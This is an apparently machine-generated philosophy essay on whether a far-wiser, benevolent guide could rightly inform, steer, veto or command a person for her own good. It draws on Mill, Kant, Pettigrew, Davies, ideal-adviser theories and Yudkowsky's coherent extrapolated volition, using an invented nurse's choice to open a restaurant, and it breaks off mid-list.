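# Being guided by a far wiser being: foresight, endorsement and the ethics of paternalism

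## The question and the terms it uses

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices without their consent and for their own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or make workers save for a pension, and doctors practise it when they hide a diagnosis to spare a patient distress. Liberal philosophers have mostly held that it is wrong unless a strong reason justifies it.

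Much of the case against paternalism is that paternalists often know too little about the people they interfere with and have interests of their own. Suppose that a guide without these failings, far wiser than any human, could advise people, steer them or stop them for their own good. Would a person endorse such guidance, and should she? Would the guide have any right to impose it on her?

By stipulation, the guide knows a person's desires, means well by her with no interest of its own at stake, and foresees the consequences of each choice open to her, including how she will feel about them afterwards.

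These stipulations rule out some familiar arguments for leaving people alone. Gerald Dworkin's early essay *Paternalism* collects several of these from the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill: that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, that they care far more about their own well-being than outsiders do, and that when society does interfere, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. Dworkin thought that such arguments could support only a presumption against paternalism, and that an absolute ban needed a different idea, that choosing has a value apart from the wisdom of what one chooses. The philosopher Kalle Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, judged that the most promising defence of a general opposition to paternalism combines our reasons against interference with a good deal of pessimism about how selfish, corrupt and incompetent would-be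 benefactors are. The guide has none of these faults, so any objection that still applies to it is an objection to paternalism itself.

### Mara and the five degrees of guidance

In an invented case, a nurse named Mara wants to put her savings into a restaurant. The guide foresees that the restaurant will close within three years and that she will lose the savings, but that she will be glad she tried. It also foresees that if it stops her, she will resent it for a year and then be content.

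The guide could do more or less about this:

- Informing: it tells Mara what it foresees and leaves the matter there.
- Advising: it recommends a course to her and argues for it.
- Steering the options: it arranges her situation so that she is likelier to keep the money, say by having her bank move it into a pension unless she objects, or by pushing up the price of the lease.
- Vetoing: it blocks the restaurant and leaves everything else open to her.
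- Commanding: it tells her what to do with the money and expects her to obey.

To say where paternalism begins on this scale takes a sharper definition. Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does so without Y's consent;
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

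In his early essay, Dworkin referred only to liberty of action and the person being coerced. Adding autonomy to the definition extends it to lies and to silence about things a person has a right to know. "Without consent" is broader than "against her will" because someone who never learns of an interference has neither agreed to it nor refused it. Because the last condition concerns what X believes, someone whose interference does only harm can still be a paternalist. Grill reports that some writers also require the paternalist to consider herself superior in some way to the other person, a belief that would be true in the guide's case.

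The definition normally excludes informing and advising. Unless Mara has agreed to the arrangement, it covers vetoing, and also commanding if the guide can make her comply. If she had asked the guide beforehand to keep her away from her savings, the guide would be like Odysseus's sailors, who refused to untie him from the mast because he had ordered them to refuse.

Some steering is therefore paternalistic and some isn't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that predictably alter people's behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing the incentives. A warning on a cigarette packet is a nudge, but it isn't paternalism as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. The same entry suggests that a nudge plausibly does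 limit autonomy if it works only because the person hasn't noticed it and would reject it if she had. Steering can also work by adding costs. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that a tax meant purely to make drink harder to get is "a measure differing only in degree" from banning it, and Grill likewise sees no clear distinction between imposing costs and outright prevention. So a pension default that Mara knows about and can cancel just by saying so isn't paternalism, but a default that depends on her not noticing it is, and so is the inflated lease.

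Foresight complicates the lower end of the scale. Patients who hear that 90% of people survive an operation are more likely to choose it than patients who hear that 10% die. A human adviser often has little idea what effect a phrasing will have, but the guide knows. Mara may keep her job if it mentions the closure first, or sign the lease if it starts with how glad she will be. It can also foresee the effect of saying nothing. The guide cannot inform her without knowing which way it is pushing her, and the most it can do about that is tell her.

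### The harm principle and the unsafe bridge

Mill's harm principle is the best-known argument against paternalism. Mill held that people may rightfully exercise power over an adult against her will only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good, physical or moral, is never a sufficient reason.

Mill meant the principle to limit the force of public opinion as well as the law. It rules out stopping Mara for her own sake, though Mill thought her own good would be a good reason to argue or plead with her. An inspector may still close her restaurant's kitchen if it is dirty, because trade is a social act and the closure protects her customers.

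Mill exempted children from his rule against compelling people for their own good. He also exempted whole societies that he considered backward, for which he saw nothing better than obedience to an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one. The second exemption is ugly, but its test is relevant to the guide. Mill held that such compulsion becomes inadmissible once conviction or persuasion can lead people to improve. This threshold is fixed and doesn't depend on how people compare with their ruler, so a nurse who can follow an argument has passed it, however much wiser the guide is.

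One of Mill's examples looks at first like an exception to the rule. A man starts across a bridge that the authorities have found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may grab him and pull him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because being free is a matter of doing what one wants, and the man has no wish to end up in the water. If there is only a danger and no certainty, a bystander should warn him and do no more, since only the man himself can judge whether his motive for crossing justifies the risk. (Children, the delirious and people too agitated or absorbed to reflect are again exceptions.)

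The ruling is harder to apply when the guide takes the bystander's place. The guide knows whether the bridge will hold, so the man's crossing is no longer a case of mere danger. It also knows his desires, so he is no longer the only judge of his motive. Both changes favour seizing him. But the guide also saw him coming and had time to warn him, and the ruling permitted force where nobody had time to give a warning.

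The rescue meets Dworkin's conditions for paternalism about consent and motive, because nobody asked the man and the rescuer acts only for his good. Whether it meets the interference condition depends on what liberty means. The rescuer interferes if liberty means having options, since he has taken one away, but not if it means doing what one desires, as Mill has it here. Grill reads the passage as an appeal to hypothetical consent, on which the man would agree if he knew the facts. He grants that many people would be grateful, but objects that invoking such consent whenever someone fails to anticipate the full consequences of an action would license far more interference than Mill could have accepted. The objection is especially strong for a far wiser guide, because compared with it everybody fails to anticipate the full consequences of nearly everything. The guide could use this reasoning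 to stop people several times a day while denying that it had interfered.

### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Soft paternalism allows interference only with choices that are not informed and voluntary, while hard paternalism also allows interference with choices that are both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows the difference with a variant of the bridge example in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist holds him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, but has to let him go on if he does know and wants to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him back.

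Most writers accept soft paternalism and reject hard paternalism, so a great deal depends on where one draws the line between them. That line depends on how voluntary a choice is, which is a matter of degree. Grill explains that voluntariness varies with how much people know, how well they reason, how calm they are, and how free they are from manipulation and compulsion. He also warns against treating a choice as involuntary merely because it will turn out badly, which amounts to imposing one's own standard of reasonableness. A being that always foresees how things turn out could easily make this mistake.

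The other distinction is between weak paternalism, which corrects a person's means to her own ends, and strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. Someone who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground is mistaken about means, so a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, his mistake, if he has made one, is about value, and only a strong paternalist may restrain him.

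The two distinctions cut across each other. Turning the man back from the bridge can fall under any combination, depending on what he knows and what he wants:

| | Weak (corrects the means) | Strong (overrides the end) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | He wants to reach the far bank and has no idea that the bridge will collapse. | He is delirious and has decided that he wants to be in the river. |
| Hard | He knows about the bridge and wants above all to arrive alive, but he can't be bothered to walk to the next one. | He knows about the bridge and, in his right mind, values the thrill of crossing it above his safety. |

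Stopping Mara from opening the restaurant would be soft paternalism only until she has heard and understood the forecast. After that it would be hard paternalism, and since the guide can tell her the forecast, it can rarely justify stopping her on soft grounds. Whether the paternalism would be weak or strong depends on why she wants the restaurant. If she wants a secure living, the restaurant defeats her own end, and stopping her would be weak paternalism. If she wants to have tried, the restaurant serves that end even though it closes, and stopping her would be strong paternalism because the guide would have to overrule the end itself. She probably wants some of both.

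### Plato and Kant

The word "paternalism" came into common use only in the late nineteenth century, but the argument for submitting to the wise goes back at least to Plato. In the *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's translation (1930), Socrates pictures the soul as a many-headed beast, a lion and a man. In some people the man is too weak to govern the animals and can only learn how to flatter them. Socrates says that such a person should, for his own benefit, be the slave of someone in whom the divine part rules. He thinks it is better for everyone to live under divine and intelligent rule, "preferably indwelling and his own, but in default of that imposed from without". Rule from outside is therefore second best for Plato, so a guide that could help Mara govern herself well would be better than one that governed her.

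In the *Statesman* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1925), a visitor known as the Stranger expresses no such preference when he compares the expert ruler to a doctor. He says we call people doctors whether or not we consent to their treatment, and whether or not they cut and burn us, provided that they act from knowledge and leave us healthier. In the same way, he argues, the only true government is the one whose rulers possess the science of ruling, whether or not their subjects are willing. His young interlocutor finds the idea of government without laws hard to accept, but does not object to the point about unwilling subjects.

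The Stranger's reply to the protest fits the guide well. He says laws are crude because they lay down one rule for people who differ, and rulers need them only because nobody could sit beside each person all his life and tell him exactly what to do. The guide could do that. The Stranger also argues that a patient whose doctor forces him to take the better course can complain of anything except bad treatment. That is true, but it proves less than Plato needs. The analogy settles who counts as a doctor and whether the treatment was good medicine, but a patient may accept both points and still say that the doctor who cured him had no right to force him.

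Immanuel Kant took up that complaint on behalf of the subjects of a state in *Theory and Practice* (1793). No one, he wrote, can compel me to be happy according to his own conception of other people's welfare; each may seek happiness as he sees fit, so long as he leaves others the same freedom. A government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children makes them depend on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because it leaves subjects with no rights, and he rejected it even where the ruler is benevolent. According to the Kant Lexicon's entry *Despotism*, his later *Doctrine of Right* also denies that the happiness of citizens is a proper end of the state.

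Kant was writing about constitutions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a wider Kantian view that denying adults the right to make their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them as mere means to their own good. That view would also apply to the guide.

Kant's argument contains two objections, and the first is weaker against the guide than the second. The first is that people's ideas of happiness conflict and change too much for any general law to rest on them. This is a serious difficulty for a legislator, but much less of one for a being that knows what Mara in particular wants and can tailor its guidance to her. The second concerns rights. Under a paternal ruler, Mara would have only the freedom he thought good for her and no claim to any more, even if he were never wrong.

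## What a perfect forecast leaves undecided

Kant's point that ideas of happiness conflict and change also applies within a single life. Mara may want different things in five years, and what she wants then may depend on which path she takes. The guide foresees this, but no fact about her future is itself a judgement that one life is better for her than the other. To advise her, the guide also needs a standard for what makes a life go well, and a being could have perfect foresight without the right standard.

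### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

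Suppose the guide adds to its two forecasts that Mara's days at the restaurant will be long and anxious, and that her contentment as a nurse will last for decades. A hedonist adds up the feelings and prefers nursing. A desire theorist who goes by what Mara wants now may well prefer the restaurant, because she most wants to have tried, even if it makes her less happy. An objective-list theorist prefers the restaurant if achievement is at the top of the list, and nursing if security is.

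These theorists agree on every fact about Mara's future, so a more detailed forecast wouldn't reduce their disagreement. A far wiser being might also know which theory is correct, if any is, but that would be a different kind of wisdom from foresight. The guide could foresee everything Mara will ever feel and still be wrong about whether feelings are all that matters.

Who makes the choice also matters. In *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, the philosopher Ben Davies (2017) notes that free choice might be good for people in two ways. It may make them happier, since they dislike interference, or it may be part of what makes a life good. If it is part of what makes a life good, a nursing career that Mara chose could be better for her than an otherwise identical one that followed a veto.

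### Choices that change the chooser

The desire theorist's verdict above relied on Mara's present desires, which her choice may alter. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can learn from descriptions. Some experiences also change a person's core preferences and values, as becoming a parent often does. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, parts of her account go back to David Lewis's work on what experience teaches and to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that big decisions aren't subject to rationality because they tend to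 transform the person who makes them.

The guide knows what running a restaurant would be like for Mara but, if Paul is right, cannot put this into words for her. She might understand every sentence of the forecast and still lack something relevant to the choice. That complicates the earlier claim that the guide can rarely stop her on soft paternalist grounds because it can tell her the forecast. However, if an informed choice required knowing what the experience is like, nobody could make an informed choice to have a first child, and a soft paternalist could stop every would-be parent. It seems more sensible to count Mara as informed once she knows everything that words can convey, including that they leave something out.

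*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI estimates of things like a person's employability cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted future. Part of the objection is that a score makes an uncertain future look settled, which doesn't apply to a guide whose forecasts are certain. But the paper also borrows Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, which means facing the choice as one's own, and drifting into it through inertia or circumstance. People can be happy or miserable either way. If the guide inflates the lease and Mara stays in nursing because nothing else turns up, her later contentment doesn't make nursing a life she opted for.

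### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes a way to choose when one's values will change. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, each of whom scores the possible lives by how much she values them. The present self decides for all of them. For each option, she takes a weighted average of the scores that the selves in the resulting life would give that life, and she picks the option with the highest average. She would also weight uncertain outcomes by their probability, but the guide's foresight makes this unnecessary.

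Suppose the guide foresees these scores:

| | Restaurant | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Mara now | 7 | 5 |
| Mara after the restaurant | 6 | 4 |
| Mara after nursing | 3 | 9 |

Each later Mara approves of the path that produced her, so asking which choice she will be glad of yields two answers. (Whether later approval can count as consent is a separate question.)

Let *w* be the weight of the present self, and leave past selves out for now. The later self who lives each life gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*:

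- Restaurant: 7*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + *w*
- Nursing: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

The restaurant scores higher when 6 + *w* is greater than 9 − 4*w*, which is when *w* is more than 0.6. With equal weights, nursing scores 7 and the restaurant 6.5. If the present self has three quarters of the weight, the restaurant scores 6.75 and nursing 6.

Counting past selves can change the result. Suppose that an earlier Mara worked night shifts to save for the restaurant, and that her scores were the same as Mara's are now. If the past, present and later selves each get a third of the weight, the restaurant averages 6.67 and nursing 6.33, so equal weighting now favours the restaurant.

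The method counts how much each self values their life as well as which life they prefer, and its verdicts can be surprising. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew describes someone who scores parenthood at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. If he adopts a child, his scores will fall to 12 and 8. If he doesn't, they will stay the same. He therefore prefers parenthood both before and after the decision, whatever he decides. Yet if his present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood averages 99 and remaining child-free averages 120, so the method favours remaining child-free. Pettigrew thinks this is the right result, because it is better to live with a slight regret than to live a life one values very little. A guide using the method could therefore steer someone away from an option that he would prefer at every moment of his life.

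Much therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew thinks that every self is owed some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may be owed more, and so may a future self whom the decision especially affects. Beyond these obligations, a person may favour the selves she identifies with. This leaves a range of permissible weights, and Mara's could fall on either side of 0.6. The guide can foresee what weights she will use, but if several are permissible, it can't use foresight to identify a single correct one.

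Pettigrew argues that a government considering a nudge should use the citizen's own weights. It should also nearly always follow her view of what is rational, even if she cares very little about her retired self. It may, however, correct a view she holds only because of misleading evidence. If Mara gives her present self a weight of 0.7, the restaurant scores higher, 6.7 to 6.2. A guide that stopped her because it preferred equal weights would replace her judgement with its own where she had made no mistake.

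### Can different selves' scores be compared?

One objection to this arithmetic is that the scores of different selves may not be on the same scale. To measure how much one self values an outcome, we can ask what gamble between her best and worst outcomes she would accept in exchange for it. This gives us numbers, but their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Subtracting 3 from both scores of Mara after nursing, for instance, gives 0 and 6, which describe her preferences as well as 3 and 9 did. But nursing now averages 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 − *w*, and scores below the restaurant whenever the present self has any weight. The threshold of 0.6 is meaningful only if one Mara's 9 and another Mara's 7 are on a common scale.

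Pettigrew considers several ways to construct a common scale for different selves. Setting every self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1 fails, because someone could then raise the score of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's place and comparing the results. This may fail for the choices at issue, since Paul denies that people can imagine being their transformed selves.

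Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Suppose Mara now scores the restaurant at 7, nursing at 5 and a desk job at 3. Years later, as a contented nurse, she judges that nursing has risen in her estimation by as much as the old gap between the restaurant and the desk job, and that the restaurant has fallen by the same amount. On her old scale, her later scores are then 5 + 4 = 9 for nursing and 7 − 4 = 3 for the restaurant. Two such comparisons are enough to fix the zero and the unit of her new scale relative to the old one.

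This relies on Mara remembering how badly she once wanted the restaurant. Contented people may misremember such things, but the guide wouldn't. Pettigrew holds that the strength of a desire is a real quantity, shown by how disappointed people are when they don't get what they want and by the risks they will take to get it. If so, the guide knows how the scores compare even when Mara doesn't. But if Pettigrew is wrong, there may be no fact about how they compare, and then no guide could average them.

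### Interfering for the sake of a later self

Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own choices. Davies argues that a foreseeable change in someone's values can justify interfering with her choices, even when she is competent and fully informed. He describes such interference as both hard and strong paternalism.

Davies's main example is a woman who cares far more about her youth than about her old age. She spends everything she earns and neglects her health, knowing perfectly well what will follow. When she is old, poor and ill, she rejects the values behind those choices. Davies distinguishes this from ordinary regret, in which someone who loses a sensible bet may regret the loss but still think she was right to take the risk. He thinks it is permissible to make the woman save, for example by withholding some of her earnings until she is old.

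Davies considers three objections to paternalism and argues that each loses its force here. First, people normally know their own values better than outsiders do, so it seems arrogant to overrule them. But a young woman has no special insight into what she will value at seventy, and others may be better placed to predict it. Second, it seems good for people to run their own lives. But if we leave her alone, she will run hers only while she is young, because her choices will leave her without the means to live as she sees fit later. Third, interference seems disrespectful. Davies replies that we can interfere without regarding her as incompetent or mistaken, because her earlier and later judgements conflict and we are taking both into account.

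Davies also gives a positive reason to act, which is that we generally have some reason to prevent or relieve suffering when the sufferer cannot do so herself, and the old woman cannot go back and save. That could also be a reason to rescue her when she is old, which would not be paternalistic. Davies grants this and favours prevention mainly because rescue is often much more expensive for everyone else. If a sufficiently capable guide could rescue her at little cost, this reason for interfering earlier would disappear.

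Critics may also ask why the later judgement should prevail. Davies would favour neither judgement automatically, but would compare what the woman stands to lose at each stage. This is a good reply to someone who treats self-direction as one interest among others, but it is less convincing to someone who believes in sovereignty, a person's final authority over her own life, because on that view the choice is hers even if she weighs the losses badly.

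Ordinary paternalists must also act on changes in values that may never happen. Davies thinks a serious enough risk can justify interference, since ignoring how a person might change does not respect her. But he would not stop someone from getting a tattoo she might come to hate, because it is unlikely to prevent her from living by her new values. He suggests that a minimal case for interference would involve a considerable risk that she will both fall below some decent standard of living and see her earlier choice very differently. With a perfect forecast, the guide can at least avoid interfering with people whose values will not change.

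Even if Davies is right, his argument doesn't justify stopping Mara. The woman in his example comes to reject the choice that harmed her, but Mara would still score the restaurant above nursing afterward, so she would have no such complaint. She would think poorly of the restaurant if she stayed in nursing, but if she stayed because the guide stopped her, the guide would have partly shaped the values behind that judgment.

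Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges someone into parenthood before she has decided how much weight to give her future self. She will endorse her new values afterwards, so on many liberal accounts the nudge doesn't violate her autonomy. Pettigrew still thinks it is wrong, because an actor with great power over her life would be shaping her goals. He says some people would object to this on principle, and others because such power tends to end badly. A guide's foresight and goodwill may answer the practical worry, but they don't answer the objection of principle.

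### Forecasts that change the choice

So far the guide has only had to make its forecast. Announcing it can change what Mara does. If the guide tells her either that she will open the restaurant or that she will stay in nursing, she may respond in four ways:

| What she does if told "restaurant" | What she does if told "nursing" | Which announcement would be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Restaurant | Only "restaurant" |
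| Nursing | Nursing | Only "nursing" |
| Restaurant | Nursing | Either |
| Nursing | Restaurant | Neither |

In the last row, Mara does the opposite of what the guide announces, so it cannot announce her choice correctly, even though it knows how she would respond to anything it might say. In the row above, she does whatever the guide announces, so either announcement would be true. The guide then cannot use accuracy to choose between them, and by picking one it decides which life she will lead.

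A prediction may influence people even if nobody tells them what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take only that box and nothing otherwise. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes would always yield $1 more than taking only Box B. In fact, the AI made no real predictions.

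In the first study, with 200 participants, 41% took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, with 601 participants, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and about 15% with a random device. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the certain dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

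Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is probably too high, since some people took only Box B even when nothing had predicted their choice. Others said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI predicted, so they were hardly deferring to it.

About 42.9% of participants in the AI conditions took only Box B. The researchers put the resulting average loss of earnings at between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI always predicts. If Box B is always full, each of these participants gives up $1 of a possible $4, or a quarter of the available earnings. If it is always empty, each gives up the only dollar on offer.

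Naito and Shirado attribute the effect to participants treating their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. By their formula, this reasoning favours taking only Box B if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the second study estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, which is too low. Those who took one box did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both, so the reason for the AI's effect is less clear than the effect itself.

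Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In the third study, 303 people read stories with a similar structure, about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice 26.7% of the time when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 36.6% when human experts had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds against an AI that always made the same prediction, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the increase came mainly from people who kept finding Box B empty and began to take both boxes, which they might have done even if they had no faith in the AI. It is more telling that 30.6% of the people who kept finding Box B empty still took only that box in the last round, about twice the share who did so with the random device in the second study.

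Unlike the AI in these experiments, the guide can predict what people will do, so anyone who took only Box B would leave with $3 and anyone who took both would leave with $1. Decision theorists still disagree about which choice is rational. A forecast could also influence Mara even if the guide never announced it. If she knew that the guide had already foreseen her decision, she might try to work out what it had seen instead of asking whether she wanted the restaurant.

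## Coherent desires and the restrictions made in their name

There may be no settled answer to whether Mara wants the restaurant. People often want things they can't combine, and sometimes their desires contradict one another outright. A guide trying to help Mara get what she really wants would first have to work out which of her conflicting desires count, and it might then stop her from acting on the others.

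Desires are coherent if a person can rank them without contradiction and doesn't reject them on reflection. The simplest way to fail the first condition is to have a cycle of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### A preference cycle and its three repairs

Suppose Mara could also leave nursing to run a food stall. She prefers the restaurant to nursing because she wants to have tried. She prefers nursing to the stall because, if she can't have a proper restaurant, she would rather keep a secure job. She prefers the stall to the restaurant because it would put far less of her savings at risk. Each preference makes sense on its own, but no ranking of the three options is consistent with all three preferences.

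The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they make a person exploitable. Suppose Mara is a nurse and will pay $100 to move to any option she prefers to the one she has. She pays to swap nursing for the restaurant, pays again to swap the restaurant for the stall, and pays a third time to go back to nursing. She is where she started and has lost $300. Someone who foresaw this could refuse the first trade and lose nothing. The cycle is still a problem for a guide, because whatever the guide recommends, Mara would prefer something else.

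Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Restaurant over nursing | Nursing, stall, restaurant |
| Nursing over stall | Stall, restaurant, nursing |
| Stall over restaurant | Restaurant, nursing, stall |

All three rankings are consistent, each changes only one preference, and each puts a different option first. A guide that aimed only to make Mara's desires coherent could therefore send her into any of the three lives.

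The guide could break the tie by reversing Mara's weakest preference. If she only slightly prefers nursing to the stall, this rule puts the stall first. But the rule goes beyond coherence by assuming that stronger desires deserve more protection, and some of people's strongest desires are cravings and fears they would gladly lose. The guide could instead ask which preference Mara would give up on reflection. That may settle the matter, but her answer may also depend on whether she thinks first about her savings or her night shifts.

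Mara's preferences may also need no repair. Staying in nursing might feel like a defeat to her if she has turned down a restaurant, but merely prudent if she has turned down a stall. If so, she is comparing four options, and her preferences fit a single ranking from best to worst: nursing after turning down the stall, the stall, the restaurant, and nursing after turning down the restaurant. A guide that knew her well would check for this before correcting her. It would also have to check that the difference really matters to her, since splitting options finely enough can explain away any cycle.

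### What a better-informed Mara would want

Consistency is a thin standard, and many philosophers have added knowledge to it. Loeb (1995) gives the example of wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney and not the accused. The desire vanishes, and its disappearance looks like progress. Ideal-adviser theorists generalise from such cases. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

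1. What is good for a person must have some connection with her own desires. As *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts the thought, the ends by which we judge how well her life goes mustn't be completely alien to her.
2. Her actual desires may rest on ignorance or bad reasoning, and satisfying those may do her no good.
3. Correcting her information and reasoning improves her desires, and the improved desires are still hers.
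4. So what is good for her is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and fully rational.

The philosopher Peter Railton developed the best-known version in the 1980s. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated and will get worse if he drinks it. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want any.

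On Railton's account, the informed self considers what to want for someone in the actual person's situation. This matters because the two selves have different needs. A fully informed Mara would have no use for a bookkeeping course, but she might want the actual Mara to take one.

Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He later explained the difference between advice and example with the case of a squash player who has just lost badly. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand, but this player is so angry that he will hit the winner with his racket if he gets close. His rational self would advise him to leave the court at once, even though he himself would shake the winner's hand if he were the one who had lost.

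Smith's fully rational person also makes her desires fit together as a unified whole, and Smith expected all fully rational people to end up wanting the same things for any given situation. If he is right, fully rational people would accept at most one of Mara's three repaired rankings. But that is a prediction about where reasoning leads, and we can't tell from the three rankings which one, if any, they would accept.

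If an ideal-adviser theory is correct, the guide's job looks easy. The guide foresees what each life would be like for Mara and how she would react to any piece of information, so it only has to work out what an ideal Mara would want for the actual Mara and tell her.

### Can one person be informed about every life?

Critics doubt that there is a fact about what a fully informed Mara would want. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) examines the "birds-eye point of view" that the theories rely on, from which a person would know what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. This point of view is hard to imagine because it requires more than facts on a page. Premise 3 is plausible partly because the adviser's knowledge is vivid, and, as Paul argued about transformative experience, nobody can learn from a description what some lives are like.

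Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers two ways a person could get such knowledge. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but each life would then affect how she experienced the next, so she would never learn what the later ones are like for someone who hasn't lived the earlier ones. Alternatively, she could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have to combine outlooks that no single person could hold at once, and her verdict might depend on how she coped with the shock of recovering them. Sobel concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable.

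Murphy (1999) quotes what may be Sobel's deepest point, that the limitations these theorists idealise away help shape how we value things. For example, part of what Mara would enjoy in the restaurant's first year is the hope that it will last. An adviser who knows when it will close can't share that hope and may well undervalue the year.

The second objection is that even if there is an informed Mara, it is unclear why her wishes should matter to the actual one. Rosati argues that becoming fully informed could change a person so much that her wishes lose their authority over the person she used to be. Sobel adds the possibility that the informed self would see the actual self's life as we might see our own life after severe brain damage, and think her better off dead. Murphy compares this objection to a familiar complaint about John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from a contract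 made by imaginary people. The complaint is that it isn't obvious that their agreement binds anyone real.

Defenders can reply that to choose between nursing and the restaurant, Mara needs to know only those two lives rather than every life she might lead, and perhaps only the features of them that would change her mind. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self can't reasonably want Mara to have a desire unless she could come to have it rationally, which depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to her. On this view, the theory gives a guide much less to enforce, because the guide could explain to Mara most of what it could rightly want for her.

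The guide's knowledge doesn't solve the full theory's problem. The guide can know what each life is like without being Mara, but the theory defines her good by what *she* would want, and if no single informed Mara exists, there are no such wishes for the guide to discover. It could foresee the wishes of many partly informed Maras, but would then have to weigh them against one another, as Pettigrew does with past, present and future selves.

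### Why improve desires at all?

David Enoch made a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a watch with a failing battery will show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no need to check the battery.

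Someone who thinks that Mara's good is independent of her desires can also explain why those desires should be informed: ignorant desires are unreliable evidence of what is good for her. Ideal-adviser theorists can't give this explanation, because they think desires make things good for her. It is unclear why, on their view, uninformed desires can't do this too.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, proposes that moving from actual responses to ideal ones is legitimate if there is a reason for it that fits our reasons for caring about actual responses in the first place. Someone who wants water because she is thirsty is not helped by the fact that there would have been water in other circumstances. Colours may be different. Perhaps an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light, and whether we can rely on how it would look to them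 depends on why we tied colour to appearances at all.

Sobel later offered a reason of the right kind. A desire is a response to an option, and a misinformed person isn't responding to the option she will get. If Mara wants the lease because she wrongly believes that the kitchen works, she wants a different lease. This gives a reason to correct her beliefs without supposing that her good is independent of her desires. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

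Sobel's reply seems good, but it covers less than the theories need. It explains why Mara should know about the kitchen, but not why she should have perfectly coherent desires, or why her informed wishes should prevail when she understands the options and still disagrees with those wishes. It therefore gives much more support to a guide that informs her than to one that stops her.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

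The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for everyone at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that, because its makers can't be trusted to write down the right values, a superintelligent AI should work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act on those wishes where they agree.

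He starts from a single person. Someone has to choose between two boxes, wants the diamond that one of them contains, and picks box A, although the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which she wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what she wants in this sense her volition. Most cases are harder, and he names three measures of the difficulty:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.
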